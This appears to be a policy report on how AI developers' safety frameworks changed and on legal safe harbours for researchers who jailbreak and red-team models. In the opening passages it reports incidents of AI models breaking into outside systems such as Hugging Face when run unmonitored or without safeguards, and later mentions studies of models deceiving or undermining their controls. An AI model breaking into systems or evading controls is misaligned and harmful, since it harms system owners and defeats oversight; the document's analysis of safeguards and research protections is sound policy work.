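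At the Critical level, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release, and the company delayed parts of Astra's development while it built them. An accident also led OpenAI to change its practices. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a different model broke into Hugging Face, and that nobody was running the monitoring system on it because OpenAI had underestimated the model. The company paused some training for about two weeks, then made monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which takes roughly 20% extra computing.

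These accidents showed that testing models without safeguards can be hazardous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the Claude models that got into outside systems had intentionally been run without cyber safeguards, and that a tester's misconfigured environment had connected them to the internet. A similar incident occurred during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. Developers still need such tests, but once a model can attack real computers, removing its safeguards for an evaluation creates a risk that a framework should cover.

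### Do thresholds move when safeguards fail?

Critics say that companies revise their frameworks when meeting them becomes inconvenient. The clearest example is the narrowing of ASL-3 security in May 2025. Another came on 18 August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework just as Astra approached the Critical level. OpenAI said the framework, written mostly in 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building.

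The Astra case only partly supports the charge. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company declared the Critical threshold crossed, added safeguards, and released the model on 3 September. OpenAI did not raise the threshold to keep the model below it. The weak point was that OpenAI itself decided that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A company that judges its own safeguards can release a model that has crossed a threshold without changing the threshold.

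Competition explains more of the loosening than failed safeguards do. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic refused to treat dangers in its own models as acceptable because rival models had similar ones, to avoid a "race to the bottom". Version 3 allows this comparison. If Anthropic believes that the industry as a whole is creating a high level of risk, it may still go ahead partly because its own contribution is small, provided that it explains its reasoning and its board and an independent trust approve.

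OpenAI made a similar change in 2025. According to AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*, the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's conditions include publicly announcing any adjustment and keeping its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

The companies reply that the newer frameworks are more demanding on the points that matter most. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promises "stronger requirements" for reducing risk in practice. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. In return for the weaker promise, it now publishes regular reports on its models' risks and grades itself against public goals. Outside experts must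 review the reports in some cases.

GovAI, the research centre whose staff had commented on NIST's guidance, accepts part of this defence in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It thinks honesty about constraints is better than promises a company will not keep, but fears that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It also notes that the new reports still depend largely on what the company chooses to disclose.

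Developers have strengthened their safeguards since 2023, and attack evidence is a main reason. They have added classifiers alongside refusals, pay outsiders to try to break the safeguards, and test versions of their models altered as an attacker would alter them. They have also weakened their promises to stop, mostly because of competition. Attack evidence contributed to a lesser extent, by making it hard for any company to guarantee that its safeguards would hold.

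The law may limit how much further developers can loosen their safety frameworks, since companies that signed the EU code must keep one and California requires large developers to publish one. But OpenAI and Anthropic both address their legal duties in documents separate from their voluntary frameworks. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* for this purpose in May, and its Preparedness Framework still covers practices that go beyond the law. A company can weaken the voluntary document without breaching the legal one, so anyone checking its promises has to read both.

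On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This went further than Anthropic's policy required, since the policy lets the company pause whenever it sees fit but in most circumstances does not oblige it to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay published with the announcement, Amodei (2026) writes that the risk of misuse depends on which safeguards developers build "and how they test them", and sets out principles for legislation alongside Anthropic's voluntary steps.

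## Legal protection for researchers who attack models

Attacking a developer's safeguards is the surest way for outsiders to check them, but in early 2024 the leading AI companies' terms of service forbade this. A company could sue researchers or close their accounts for trying a jailbreak. Some of the people behind the 2023 attacks asked for protection, and official texts now include part of what they proposed.

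### Suspended accounts and the threat of lawsuits

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, March 2024) described the problem. Its 23 authors included Yi Zeng and Peter Henderson, who had worked on the study of fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Daniel Kang, who had helped remove GPT-4's refusals.

The team knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, but it withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. The case it describes concerns copyright, not jailbreaks. An artist reported that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem", and the company repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning. The artist lost hundreds of dollars in fees, and bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account.

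Other evidence came from informal conversations among the team and their colleagues. Some researchers delayed their work, chose milder attacks or shared results only with close contacts. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that this sample leaves out anyone who was too worried to start. The paper is therefore good evidence that suspensions happened, but not of how common they were.

Fear of losing an account also influenced which models researchers studied. Much of the research used Llama 2, partly because nobody can suspend a researcher who runs a downloaded model. This helps explain why regulators' evidence on fine-tuning attacks draws so heavily on Llama 2.

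The legal risk came mainly from two US laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil suits over unauthorised access to a computer. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. The team's examples of researchers facing these laws come from ordinary computer security. The closest AI example is the *New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI, in which OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking.

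### The two safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise not to act against people who follow agreed rules. Longpre and colleagues asked companies to offer two.

Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue or threaten anyone who does research in good faith and follows its vulnerability disclosure policy, the published rules for reporting a weakness and making it public. It would waive any terms of service that forbid the research. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the work was done in good faith.

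The technical safe harbour covers researchers' accounts. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers, and would offer a transparent appeal and reinstate accounts it had wrongly suspended. It could not restrict research on the grounds that the results might harm its interests.

In return, researchers would test only permitted systems, protect users' data and report weaknesses promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

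Under the team's proposal, protection depends on what people do, so criminals who call themselves researchers would lose it if they broke the rules. This works less well for account bans than for lawsuits, because a court can examine the conduct afterwards, while a company has to decide quickly whether to block someone who keeps asking about pathogens. The team therefore suggests that universities or non-profits vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse of the access they grant. Companies unwilling to share decisions about access could rely on appeals instead.

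The team's most important condition for the legal safe harbour was that the company must not be the only judge of good faith. Meta and Anthropic already had safe harbours, but both reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Their safe harbours also covered traditional security problems, such as unauthorised account access, but not jailbreaks.

OpenAI read an early draft of the proposal before it was published and extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". The only source for this is the team that wrote the proposal, and they found the new scope somewhat ambiguous. Even so, it is unusually direct evidence of influence, because the company changed its rules in response to a particular paper.

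A company can waive its own legal claims against researchers but cannot protect them from prosecution. Asking an image generator for illegal material, for example, can be a crime whatever the motive. Longpre and colleagues wanted governments to issue guidance on this, as the US Justice Department did in 2022 when it said that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research.

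### Deciding what counts as a flaw

Both safe harbours assume that researchers know what to report. In ordinary software, a researcher tells the vendor about a vulnerability privately and gives it time to fix the problem before disclosing it publicly. Applying this to AI is harder because everyone expects models to make mistakes. For example, a simple method that gets any message past a spam filter is worth reporting, unlike a single message that gets through.

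Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, propose a broader category, the "flaw", which is any unexpected behaviour outside a model's defined intent and scope. The developer would publish that intent and scope, and an automated process would help reproduce reported problems. An independent panel would settle disputes. Without one, a company could dismiss a valid report as an expected error, or a misleading report could damage trust in a sound system.

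The problem has persisted beyond the models of 2024. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which presents its own system for reporting flaws, repeats the point that existing disclosure arrangements offer little precedent for many problems specific to machine learning.

### What NIST and the EU code kept

In Practice 6.4 of the second draft of NIST AI 800-1, the U.S. AI Safety Institute advises developers to publish a disclosure policy for "model flaws", citing Cattell and colleagues, and a safe harbour policy, citing Longpre and colleagues. In the safe harbour policy, developers should promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers or restrict their accounts. This advice combines the two safe harbours in one sentence, so both the citation and the content are evidence of influence.

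Measure 3.5 of the EU code, drafted by Samwald and colleagues, forbids "any legal or technical retaliation" against certain evaluators. The measure cites no research. The 2024 proposal also paired legal and technical protection, which suggests that the drafters drew on it but does not prove it. Some of the conditions are similar too, but rules against disrupting a service or misusing personal data were already common in security research.

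| | Longpre and colleagues (2024) | NIST second draft (2025) | EU code (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Anyone doing good-faith research under the policy | External safety researchers acting in good faith under the policy | Independent external evaluators given access by the company |
| Legal action | No suits or threats, and a waiver of terms | No legal action | No legal retaliation |
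| Accounts | Reasonable efforts not to penalise, with appeals and reinstatement | No restrictions | No technical retaliation |
| Who judges conduct | Not the company alone | Not stated | Five listed conditions, with no appeals process |
| Delay before publication | Agreed period, usually 90 days | Left to the company's policy | At most 30 business days, except in exceptional cases |
| Model with fewer safeguards | Not part of the two promises | Consider for vetted researchers | Required, unless the model is no riskier than one already counted as safe |

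NIST kept the promises but did not recommend an independent adjudicator. A company could follow Practice 6.4 fully and still reserve sole discretion over who acted in good faith, the clause that Longpre and colleagues most wanted to remove. Practice 6.3 recommends a formal process for adjudicating concerns but does not include Cattell and colleagues' proposal that someone outside the company run it.

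NIST also narrowed the meaning of "flaw" to issues that could lead to deliberate misuse, including weak safeguards. This definition suits a document about misuse and clearly covers jailbreaks, but it leaves out biased answers, which were one of the main reasons Cattell and colleagues wanted a broader word than "vulnerability".

The EU code gives more protection to fewer people. Suppose a student with an ordinary subscription finds a jailbreak, reports it and later publishes it, and the company closes the account. Under the 2024 proposal the student could appeal, and under NIST's advice the company should not have closed the account. On its most natural reading, the code's Measure 3.5 protects only evaluators whom the company has accepted under its published criteria, so it would not protect the student.

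Accepted evaluators get free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They also get the model's written reasoning where available. The company may not train on their tests without permission. Most people who attack models from outside cannot compare the two versions.

In place of a general test of good faith, the code sets five conditions. Evaluators must not:

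- intentionally disrupt the model's availability without permission;
- intentionally misuse sensitive user data, or keep any they come across longer than they legally must;
- intentionally use their access in ways that pose a significant risk to public safety;
- use their findings to threaten anyone;
- ignore the company's disclosure procedure.

These are easier to check than a researcher's motives, but the third could still cause disputes. A company might argue that publishing a working jailbreak breaches it, and the evaluator might reply that publication is the purpose of the test.

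The code also allows less delay than the 2024 proposal. Its limit of 30 business days is about six weeks, less than half the usual 90 days. Companies can take longer only if it is "exceptionally necessary", for example because publication would materially increase systemic risk.

The code also carries more weight than NIST's unfinished draft, but only for its signatories. Meta, one of the companies whose sole discretion Longpre and colleagues had criticised, has not signed it and so is not bound by Measure 3.5.

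### The Copyright Office's refusal

Researchers also tried to change the law. Every three years, the US Copyright Office considers exemptions from section 1201. In the 2024 round, petitioners asked for one covering "trustworthiness" research on AI, including tests for biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing outputs.

The Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, recommended against the proposed DMCA exemption for AI researchers. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, she acknowledged that trustworthy AI matters but found that the harms petitioners described came from "third-party control of online platforms", not from section 1201. She thought legislators or another agency might be better placed to act. NTIA, which had just reported on open-weight models, made a different recommendation. The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision,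 adopted Perlmutter's recommendations in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

According to the final rule in the Federal Register (2024), the Register recommends an exemption only when most of the evidence supports it. Petitioners must therefore show that section 1201 itself hinders lawful uses of copyrighted works. A suspended account is weak evidence of this because the company's terms allow the suspension regardless of copyright law.

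The Copyright Office refused the exemption on grounds of scope, without judging the research. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office as saying that the request "simply is not within the scope of 1201". The refusal does not mean that jailbreaking a model is illegal.

Perlmutter's reasoning supports the case for a technical safe harbour. If the main obstacle is a company's control over accounts, a copyright exemption would not have removed it. Still, the decision left researchers without a clear legal assurance to show a cautious university lawyer. The next round is due in 2027.

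### Evaluators inside the companies in 2026

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting selected outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators can see far more than a researcher with an ordinary account, including information that Measure 3.5 does not require companies to share.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announces employee-like access for six staff of the non-profit evaluator METR. METR publishes its own risk assessments, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto them. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

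Press coverage emphasised different parts of the agreement. Boero (2026) wrote in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic would be unable to silence the evaluators. EconoTimes noted in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings. Both accounts are accurate, and readers need both to understand how independent the reports are.

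OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Under these agreements, described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

Two of the assessors have described their terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks spent on site reviewing the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Neither pilot focuses on how easily a user can jailbreak a model.

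Apollo Research also secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. A redacted report can look complete, but readers who know that the evaluators could not examine a particular system will not mistake a lack of findings about it for a good result.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements do not meet Altman's pledge of 12 September.

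### Reasons for limiting publication

Anthropic says it does not make everything public because some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The first reason justifies withholding a working jailbreak, but rarely justifies withholding how often it succeeded or how long it took to find. The second reason protects the company more than the public. It is reasonable when evaluators see trade secrets, as long as the company does not classify embarrassing results as trade secrets.

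Delays also give the developer of a hosted model time to repair a weakness before others exploit it, but a finding published after the repair may be impossible to check. Cattell and colleagues point out that users often cannot tell which version they are using, and that once the company has fixed a problem, nobody outside can reproduce it.

Both companies signed the EU code, but their agreements with evaluators do not necessarily breach its limit on delay. A permanent redaction blocks part of a report for longer than the limit of 30 business days, but the code's exception could cover it if the passage would help someone build a weapon. That exception is a poor fit for commercial redactions, though the code separately preserves confidentiality where EU law requires it. Measure 3.5 was also written for evaluators testing a model already on the market, not for people reading a company's internal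 records.

Longpre and colleagues warned in 2024 that a company running a researcher access programme can favour people it already knows, and the agreements do not solve this problem. The evaluators are well regarded, but Anthropic and OpenAI chose them, and both chose METR. A researcher with an ordinary account still depends on each company's own safe harbour policy.
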